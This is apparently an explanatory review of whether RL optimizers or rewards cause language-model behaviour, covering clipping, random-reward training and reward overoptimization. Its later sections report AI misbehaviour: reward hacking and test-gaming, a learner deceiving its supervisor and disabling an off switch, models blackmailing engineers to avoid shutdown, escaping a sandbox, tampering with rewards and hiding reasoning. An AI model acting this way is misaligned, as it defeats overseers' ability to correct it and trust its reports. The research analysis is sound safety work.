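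Token ratios can also be very large, so developers often cap them or discard tokens with extreme ratios. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the ratios in a trained mixture-of-experts model. A few tokens had such large ratios that the upper bound on the gradient's error with exact token-level correction was more than 20 times the corresponding bound on noise without correction.

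Capping the ratios reduces this noise but brings back some of the drift. Suppose the sampler's probabilities are (0.99, 0.01), the trainer's are (0.95, 0.05), and every response earns a reward of 1. Without correction, the expected update to the first logit is 0.04. Exact ratios reduce it to zero. The second token's ratio is 5, and capping it at 2 leaves an update of 0.0285, or 71% of the original drift.

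A fixed cap mostly affects tokens to which the trainer assigns low probability. Yu and colleagues show that if the trainer's odds for a token are three times the sampler's, the ratio is 2.8 when the trainer's probability is 0.1, but only 1.02 when it is 0.99. A cap of 2 would change the first ratio but not the second, although the odds differ by the same factor in both cases. Their alternative cap tightens as the trainer's probability rises, and it gave the highest average accuracy among the methods they tested on three models.

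Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, avoids ratios. It calculates the average of ∇log p under the sampler's probabilities and subtracts it from each token's gradient. In the example, this subtracts exactly 0.04. The code needs the sampler's probabilities for many possible tokens, but the top 128 were enough in their tests. The remaining gradient estimates which tokens lead to higher reward, but it is still measured on the sampler's mix of tokens.

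### Reducing the mismatch at its source

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, changed the number format instead. Most developers train with BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but rounds coarsely. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with 1.001 for FP16, an older 16-bit format. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

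They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 1,460 solvable maths problems described earlier, using two training libraries. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy in one library and 84% in the other before it collapsed. Capped token-level correction raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. GSPO stayed stable longer than this method, even though it does not use the sampler's probabilities. GRPO with a response-level correction that discarded extreme ratios did not collapse, but it learned slowly and reached 95%. With FP16, a plain policy gradient with uncapped response-level ratios reached 99%.

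Qi and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to a deployment gap. Even an exact correction maximizes the reward of the trainer's version of the policy, but users receive responses from the inference software's version. The slow learning could also explain some of the difference. With FP16, all the algorithms performed almost equally well, which suggests that some published comparisons in BF16 partly reflect how sensitive each algorithm is to rounding.

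Another option for mixture-of-experts models is to record which experts the model used during sampling and force the trainer to use the same ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this "routing replay" on a 30-billion-parameter model. A basic policy gradient with token-level correction was the most stable method when they took one step per batch, but they needed both clipping and routing replay when they split each batch into several updates. They acknowledge that routing replay changes the objective, because the trainer optimizes a model with forced experts instead of one that chooses its own.

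### Stale weights need a different remedy

More precise arithmetic does not help when the sampler is using old weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two problems separately on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved number puzzles. One sampler used coarse 8-bit arithmetic, and the other kept its initial weights throughout. The table shows accuracy after 40 steps:

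| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped token ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training without either problem reached 46.5%. Li and colleagues explain that removing the drift is enough because the numerical mismatch stays roughly constant, while staleness grows with each update and its errors feed into the next. Ratios help only while the two policies overlap. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the capped ratios no longer kept training stable at step 11, when the samples carried less than half their original information. Li and colleagues recommend updating the sampler's weights at that point.

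Forty steps with frozen weights is a harsh test, and developers usually allow much less staleness. *s³* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating language models, accepts samples at most four updates old. It also discards tokens with extreme ratios and uses score centering to remove the drift this causes.

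## Why can training on random rewards improve a model?

Researchers can separate the optimizer's effects from the reward's by assigning rewards at random. In this random-reward control, a coin flip decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, so the rewards carry no information about which responses are good. If training still changes the model in a consistent direction, something other than the reward is causing the change. In 2025, researchers reported that one popular model became much better at maths this way, and the field still disagrees about why.

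### The expected update is zero

When rewards are random, every policy earns the same on average, so the stated objective is flat and its gradient is zero. GRPO's update without clipping also averages zero. A response's advantage A depends only on the coin flips in its group, which are independent of what the response contains, so

E[A ∇log π] = E[A] × E[∇log π] = 0

The expected advantage, E[A], is zero because the advantages in each group add up to zero. If a fair coin decides each reward, swapping every 0 and 1 reverses the sign of every advantage, so each gradient is as likely as its opposite.

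Several biases from earlier sections average out under random rewards for the same reason. Dividing by the standard deviation, dividing by response length and sampling from slightly wrong probabilities all change how much a response counts, but its advantage still averages zero. A random-reward run therefore cannot reveal these biases. Clipping can still have an average effect because it treats positive and negative advantages differently. A KL penalty would also add its own gradient, but the main experiments on random rewards left it out.

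### A gain of 21 points from coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model that initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Training with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for training with rewards for correct answers. The gains were also large when the probability of receiving a random reward of 1 was set to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

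Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to 59.5%, accounting for about half of the observed gain.

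A test without training supports this explanation. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Rewarding the model for avoiding repeated text also improved its scores, so writing code was not the only useful habit.

### Can clipping turn noise into a signal?

Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping strengthens such habits. They split each batch of 1,024 responses into eight parts and took one gradient step on each. By the later steps the policy had changed, so some importance ratios were outside the clipping range, but the rewards for the next part were still independent of those ratios.

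When a token's ratio is above 1.2, only negative advantages affect the update, and when it is below 0.8, only positive ones do. If a fair coin decides each reward, groups have 16 samples and clipped samples count as zero, the average advantage is about −0.48 above the 0.8 to 1.2 range, +0.48 below it and zero inside it. Clipping therefore pushes the ratio back towards the range on average.

This push favours common tokens because the most probable ones can never reach the upper limit, so they receive only the upward push. The model becomes more confident in what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes Python.

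To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. Two used a single gradient step per batch, so that every ratio was 1. Accuracy stayed within a stable range, but these runs made only an eighth as many updates, which could explain the lack of improvement. The third deleted the clip from the code. Its results varied greatly, and some runs reached high accuracy. Averaged over several random seeds, the runs without clipping showed no meaningful gain, while those with clipping improved consistently.

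Chance alone can produce a few impressive runs. Suppose one weight controls how often a model writes code, starting at 65%, and small, unbiased random updates move that weight. The model will reach 95% code before 5% in about 61% of runs. With the accuracies above, the runs that reach 95% first gain 10 points and the others lose 20, so the average falls by about 2 points. Yet the chance that at least one of six runs improves is 99.6%. A single good run is therefore not evidence of a hidden signal, with or without clipping.

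In June 2025, Shao and colleagues called the clipping explanation a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect of random rewards to the optimizer. They compared four algorithms for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the other responses' average reward as the baseline, and under REBEL, a regression-based method. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

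Opposite results from two seeds could be noise. Oertell and colleagues found clearer evidence of a bias in a task with two equally good actions, where GRPO favoured whichever action was more likely at the start and REINFORCE did not. They suspect that both clipping and normalization contribute to the bias. But normalization alone cannot explain a consistent drift, because the normalized advantages still average zero.

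### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. In their runs with the same Qwen model, the clip affected about 0.1% of tokens on average. They calculate that, for these settings, the unclipped surrogate is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction the upper clip makes to it.

A ratio of 17 does not rule out an effect, because this bound compares only sizes, not directions. The unclipped term is positive as often as negative, so it largely cancels over many updates, while a correction that always points the same way adds up. If each update combined random noise of size 17 with a steady push of size 1, the accumulated push would match the typical accumulated noise after 289 updates. After 2,400 updates (300 batches with eight steps each), it would be nearly three times as large. The real correction may be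 smaller and less steady than this.

Chen and colleagues' training runs are a more serious challenge, because the model's accuracy on MATH-500 sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. Accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell, so greater confidence alone does not explain the gains. These results conflict with Shao and colleagues' averages. The two teams used different prompts, which may matter because this model's accuracy depends heavily on the prompt.

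Random rewards also helped some models outside the Qwen-Math family. Without clipping, a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the collapse described earlier. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, improved when Chen and colleagues trained it on AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress on those harder problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version did not make similar gains even on the easier training set.

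Chen and colleagues therefore propose that random rewards help models that are already strong relative to the training problems. If n of the G responses in a group are right, correct rewards give the right responses a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G before division by the standard deviation, while random rewards give them zero on average. Chen and colleagues call the difference "damage". For a group of 16, it falls from 4 when eight responses are right to 1.75 when 14 are right.

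The random variation around this average also shrinks as the share of right answers rises above half, which helps explain why strong models train more smoothly. This reduction does not explain why they improve, because right answers still receive a combined advantage of zero on average. The formula is also symmetric, so the damage is 1.75 both for a weak model with two right answers out of 16 and for a strong one with 14.

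### Memorized problems

The gains could also come from recalling test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. These results are strong evidence that its pretraining data contained many MATH-500 problems.

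To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. They trained the Qwen model on 700 problems of each kind and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' release.

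Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains. But their arithmetic test not only removed memorized problems but also required exact answers with many decimal places, which were hard for the model. Chen and colleagues' account would therefore also predict little benefit from random rewards.

Memorization also does not explain why the weights change when the average update is zero. Wu and colleagues attribute this change to clipping, which favours high-probability tokens. They argue that memorized answers consist mostly of such tokens, so contamination makes the change look like better reasoning.

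Chen and colleagues present their Llama result as evidence against contamination as the explanation, but they also report that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so the result does not show that a model can improve without memorized problems. The small Qwen model may also be contaminated, and its poor results suggest that memorized problems are not enough to produce a gain.

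### A low starting score

Some of the improvement may come from measuring the untrained model badly. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains partly to such evaluation artifacts. Shao and colleagues found that changing only the prompt had dramatic effects on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Prompt | Accuracy before training |
|---|---|
| Default | 49.4% |
| Short label saying that a maths problem follows | 55.8% |
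| Prompt from another research project | 63.2% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% |

Training on random rewards with the default prompt raised the model's accuracy to 70.8%, only two points above the untrained model's accuracy with the placeholder text. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the model did much better without the chat template, the fixed text that marks the parts of a conversation. They attribute much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning to the model adapting to that template.

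Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more broadly that several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', measured improvement from baselines that were too low. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that a better evaluation might raise the scores before and after training equally, leaving the gain unchanged. Shao and colleagues' experiments suggest otherwise for this model. Training with the first three prompts in the table led to similar final accuracy, so the prompts with higher accuracy before training produced smaller gains.

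### Identical samples, different models

A model's starting state affects both the responses it produces and how it changes when it learns from them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects using two checkpoints (saved versions) of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They took one from the end of its main pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens later, after the developers had switched to a mixture of higher-quality and task-focused data.

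Mao and colleagues saved each checkpoint's responses to generated arithmetic problems and assigned them random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, so that both learned from exactly the same responses and rewards. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs:

| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
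| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so that number cannot explain the difference. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation because a program generated the benchmark problems, although the model had probably seen similar ones.

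The best results overstate the typical effect. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, which is 92% of the total gain across the 16 runs in its group. The other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average, so the difference between mean gains of 0.6 and 4.5 points depends almost entirely on one run. The comparison on the later checkpoint's responses is more convincing, because the mean gains would still be 2.3 and 11.7 points without each checkpoint's best run.

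Results were just as uneven when the checkpoints trained on their own new responses. The later checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, mainly because four of its eight runs reached 59% to 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from this second stage of training, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Selecting the best run by its test accuracy also makes the reported result depend on which answers are correct. Mao and colleagues prove that random-reward training would proceed identically under any definition of a correct answer, as long as no decision about training or stopping depends on correctness. Selecting a run by accuracy breaks this condition. The best result shows what a model can reach, but detecting a bias in the optimizer requires the mean across runs, because it shows what the training procedure tends to do.

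The prompts matter too. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They suggest that the instruction elicits useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce. They also describe experiments by Clay and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained with random rewards on maths prompts, but improved little on the MATH benchmark when trained on general conversations.

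### The starting model as a third cause

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. But the experiments show that the same reward and optimizer can have very different effects on different models. A change in behaviour may therefore come from the starting model, as well as from the reward or the optimizer.

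The improvement can come from how the optimizer and the model interact. Suppose clipping makes every model more likely to follow its existing habits. That would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is more accurate when it writes more code. It would not help a version of OLMo that Shao and colleagues tested, which already wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct start with Python lowered its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

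The same reasoning applies to misbehaviour. Suppose two coding models train with the same optimizer and random rewards. Before training, one skips its tests in 70% of attempts and the other in 5%. An optimizer that strengthens common habits could raise the first figure to 90% and lower the second to 2%. The first model would get worse both because it already skipped tests often and because the optimizer reinforced that habit.

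The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random and other uninformative rewards as diagnostic controls. To isolate the optimizer's effect, such a control has to start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts as the run it is meant to explain, with enough seeds to distinguish a shift in the mean from a few lucky runs.

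## How much misbehaviour comes from the optimizer rather than the reward?

Besides using random rewards, researchers can separate the two causes by keeping a flawed reward fixed and changing only the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, did this for learners whose supervisor sometimes overrides their actions.

In the main task, the learner chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. It can then complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw that adds 1 to either reward. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs the learner's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the learner's real action with "abort", which carries a penalty of 3. In 10% of episodes, the environment reverses the learner's choice between simulation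 and reality.

They trained four algorithms on this task. Each of the first three updates its value for the first choice using a target that contains the value of a later action, while the fourth uses only the total reward. The average rewards follow from the learned policies:

| Algorithm | Later action in the target | Learned behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | Chooses reality and tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
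| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the policy | Chooses reality and tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one actually executed | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | None | Chooses reality, behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 2.7 |

Each algorithm's learned policy was the same in all 100 runs. When the supervisor intervenes, Q-learning assigns the loss of 3 to "abort", the executed action. Its estimate for exploiting the flaw in reality stays at 3, so choosing reality still has the highest estimated value. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a separate value for each state and action converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode it, provided it keeps trying every action during training. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same policy. Empirical Sarsa includes the loss of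 3 in its target for choosing reality, so it learns to avoid the supervisor. The evolution strategy tries variants of the whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward, so it learns to pass the inspection and then exploit the flaw.

All four policies exploit the same flaw in the reward, but the algorithm determines whether the supervisor catches them. Only the evolution strategy maximizes the stated objective, and it learns to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable because their failures make the flaw obvious.

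Ignoring overrides is safer in some tasks but not in others. In a task with an off switch, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it. In another task, drinking whisky gave a small reward but made later actions partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored this change to their actions too.

Langlois and Everitt did not test policy gradients. If an override depends only on the state and the chosen action, REINFORCE treats it as part of the environment, as long as the code records the action the policy chose. The update then accounts for any reward lost to the override. If the code records the executed action instead, the update attributes that lost reward to the wrong action.

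### How selection between learners can reveal a hidden incentive

Adding a second layer of optimization can also change behaviour without changing the reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduces the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −0.5. With γ = 0, the objective counts only the current reward, so a learner should defect, and REINFORCE did.

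Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, this outer loop replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth and varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still used γ = 0, but those that happened to cooperate frequently had higher rewards when the outer loop compared the learners, so it copied them. Large populations often learned to cooperate.

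Q-learning with γ = 0 failed the test in three of five runs even without an outer loop, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeats its previous action, so it mostly compares cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5.

Cooperation is harmless in this test, but the same incentive could lead a recommendation system to change its users. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service whose recommendation system learned to predict clicks. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With population-based training, the system became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The simulation assumed that recommendations influence users, so it shows only that the choice of algorithm can increase this influence.

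Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they did not benefit from their own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

Developers who train several versions of a model and release the one users prefer are also running an outer optimization loop. This loop can select for flattery even if the training reward does not, although the selection pressure is weak when there are only a few versions.

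### Language models with the same exploitable reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO, DAPO and RLOO on the same exploitable reward. GRPO was far more robust to hacking than the other two with a 2-billion-parameter model, but with an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO and DAPO were similar and both were much more robust than RLOO.

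The paper attributes GRPO's robustness to its normalization, which reduces the influence of extreme rewards and slows learning. In the smaller model, RLOO reached high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so part of the difference may come from how far each run had progressed. GRPO still had a reward-hacking rate of about 50%. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the same loophole under both RLOO and GRPO. These results suggest that the algorithm affects how much reward hacking occurs more than whether it occurs.

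Some evidence from image generation suggests that a faulty optimizer can contribute to reward hacking. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), the GRPO-Guard paper found that PPO's clipping fails in a GRPO variant for image models. GRPO-Guard fixes this by normalizing the importance ratios, and the survey lists that fix among the remedies for reward hacking.

Reward hacking can also occur without a faulty optimizer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training that follows the exact gradient of a flawed checker's reward and then tests GRPO. After only 320 sampled responses, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs.

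### Overoptimization without training

Best-of-n selection is another way to isolate the reward's effect. It generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. No weights change, so clipping, advantage estimates and Adam do not affect the result.

Suppose 1% of a model's responses are useless but trigger an error that gives them the highest possible score. If we sample 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it is one of these. With 1,000 responses, it almost certainly is.

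Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with PPO. Human labels are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized responses against the proxies, and measured the results with the gold model. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. The curves fit these formulas:

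best-of-n: d(α − βd)

PPO: d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, so the two methods looked very different at equal KL divergence. At equal proxy scores, their gold scores were more similar, although PPO reached a higher peak. Gold scores declined under both methods, which suggests that the proxy is a cause, but the different peaks show that the method also matters. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution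 that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar decline in methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The PPO formula also fitted the results for these methods, and correcting for response length did not prevent the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the possible gain to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain is at most

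σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and a large K, increasing M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises this limit by only 38%. The limit applies to any method of using the comparisons, so a better optimizer cannot exceed it.

Aouad and colleagues tested a scaling law of this form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance for both best-of-n and policy tilting, which shifts probability towards responses with high scores. The experiments did not cover PPO or GRPO. The theorem gives an upper limit on the possible gain but does not predict how much harm further optimization does.

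Even without training, the rule for choosing among sampled responses affects how much reward hacking occurs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) keeps the same reward model but adds a penalty for straying too far from the reference model. This reduces reward hacking, and performance no longer falls as the number of samples grows.

### How developers explain odd behaviour

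Developers mostly attribute the specific failures they describe to rewards, training data or software bugs. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

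This explanation concerns the balance between rewards, but the optimizer can also affect that balance. Normalization can amplify a small bonus, as in the brevity example. OpenAI does not explain how it combined or normalized the rewards, so we can't tell from its account whether the optimizer contributed.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives more specific evidence that the reward was the cause. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with those words in 76.2% of datasets.

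OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, where it explains why goblin mentions increased. But they also increased without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to the model generalizing the style and to developers reusing its outputs as training data for later models.

Flawed training tasks can also cause more serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tasks that models can cheat on, or can solve only by cheating, as "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had learned to address notes to a reviewer who did not exist, and to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

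Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that were vulnerable to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (a restricted computing environment), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had not misbehaved as much before this training. This is strong evidence that exploitable tasks can produce such behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether another algorithm would have produced less of it. Anthropic stresses that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

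In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and its investigation found no single cause. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. Milder forms of this biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of its reinforcement learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late, so training did not seem to encourage them overall.

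Anthropic also continued training from a checkpoint midway through the Mythos 5 run, using more tasks that teach appropriate limits, such as stopping when a task is impossible. The average severity of biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8 after this training, compared with 4.1 in the released model. This suggests that the mix of training tasks affected the severity, but it does not show where the behaviour came from.

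Some misbehaviour may come mainly from what a model learned before reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and concludes that safety training had not covered such situations well, so the models relied on expectations about AI from their original training text. Further training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

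Good examples could also counteract a bad reward, so their success as a remedy does not prove what caused the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also found that alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in the run without the extra documents, which is stronger evidence against the reward being the cause.

Ordinary software bugs can produce similar symptoms even when neither the reward nor the optimizer is at fault. For example, engineers at Anthropic traced forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, to a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation.

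Bugs can also change what the reward measures. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought (its written reasoning) to the reward function. That exposure could teach a model to hide its reasoning even if the optimizer worked perfectly.

None of these explanations involves clipping, normalization or another part of the optimizer. One reason may be that the optimizer rarely causes such failures. Another is that investigators usually ask what changed between two versions of a model, so they could miss a problem that both share, such as faulty length normalization.

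### Why there is usually no single percentage

The causes of misbehaviour often interact, so their separate contributions do not add up. Suppose a model cheats at the following rates:

| | Sound reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer A | 2% | 10% |
| Optimizer B | 4% | 40% |

Changing from a sound reward and optimizer A to a flawed reward and optimizer B raises cheating from 2% to 40%. If developers repair the reward first, cheating falls to 4%, which suggests that the reward caused 95% of the increase. If they switch back to optimizer A first, cheating falls to 10%, and repairing the reward then removes only 8 points, or 21% of the increase.

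Averaging over the two orders gives the reward a share of 58%. This average, known as the Shapley value, is a consistent accounting rule, but the share still depends on the chosen alternatives. For example, it could change with a different replacement for optimizer B.

In real experiments, how much a KL penalty seems to matter also depends on the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies using PPO with and without the penalty. Removing it made the policy much worse with an ordinary reward model, but the penalty was unnecessary with a reward model that gave more cautious scores.

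The harm from a faulty reward also depends on the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments by Egashira and colleagues with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6% after training with this checker, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct one. Across different checker errors, the drop in accuracy depended on how much the trigger, such as "python", raised the expected reward, multiplied by how often the model produced that trigger before training. The same error could therefore be disastrous for one model and harmless for another that almost never wrote the word.

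Whether a model finds a flaw can also depend on chance. In another experiment that the review covers, models could overwrite the tests that scored their code, but they learned to do so in only two of eight ordinary reinforcement learning runs.

A percentage can still make sense for a specific comparison, such as how much cheating falls when researchers replace RLOO with GRPO and keep the model, tasks, reward and amount of training fixed. But the results for 2- and 8-billion-parameter models show that even this percentage may not apply to another model size.

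### Which misbehaviour points to the optimizer?

The evidence that the optimizer causes misbehaviour is strongest for verbosity from GRPO's normalization, loss of diversity from clipping, and instability from the mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities. The intended reward did not require any of these problems.

Most evidence about deliberate test-gaming and flattery points to the reward or the training tasks as the cause. If deleting a failing test earns full reward, even an exact optimizer can learn to do it. The optimizer can still affect how quickly a model learns such a strategy and how often it uses it.

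These findings support the view that reward design is the main problem, at least for the serious failures that developers have described. Better optimization can make a flawed reward more dangerous, as the evolution strategy's deception shows. Training with random rewards changes some models considerably, but this does not show that the optimizer caused the kinds of cheating that developers later found.

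The opposing view, that researchers underrate algorithm details, also has good support. Krueger and colleagues argue that a performance measure specifies the desired result, while the learning algorithm helps determine how the agent achieves it. Designers cannot rule out every unwanted strategy through the reward, so it can help to choose an algorithm that is less likely to find those strategies. The code can also alter the intended reward, for example by assigning zero value to the end of an episode or amplifying a tiny bonus. In such cases, fixing a failure that seems to come from a badly designed reward may require changing the optimizer.

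## How can an auditor test which cause is at work?

Suppose that after reinforcement learning, 30% of a model's responses to maths problems are long and wrong. The cause could be the reward, the optimizer or the starting model, and an auditor can use six tests to narrow it down. The first three need only the code, a toy problem and the existing logs. The other three need new samples or training runs, but they measure how behaviour changes.

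### Derive the update from the code

The auditor starts by writing down the number by which the code multiplies ∇log π for each token. For GRPO on fresh samples, this number is proportional to

(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation × response length)

The gradient of expected reward needs only the reward minus a baseline. The effect of an extra factor depends on what it varies with:

- A constant factor only changes the learning rate.
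- A fixed factor for each prompt changes how much that prompt counts.
- A factor that depends on the response, such as 1/length, acts like a change to the reward.
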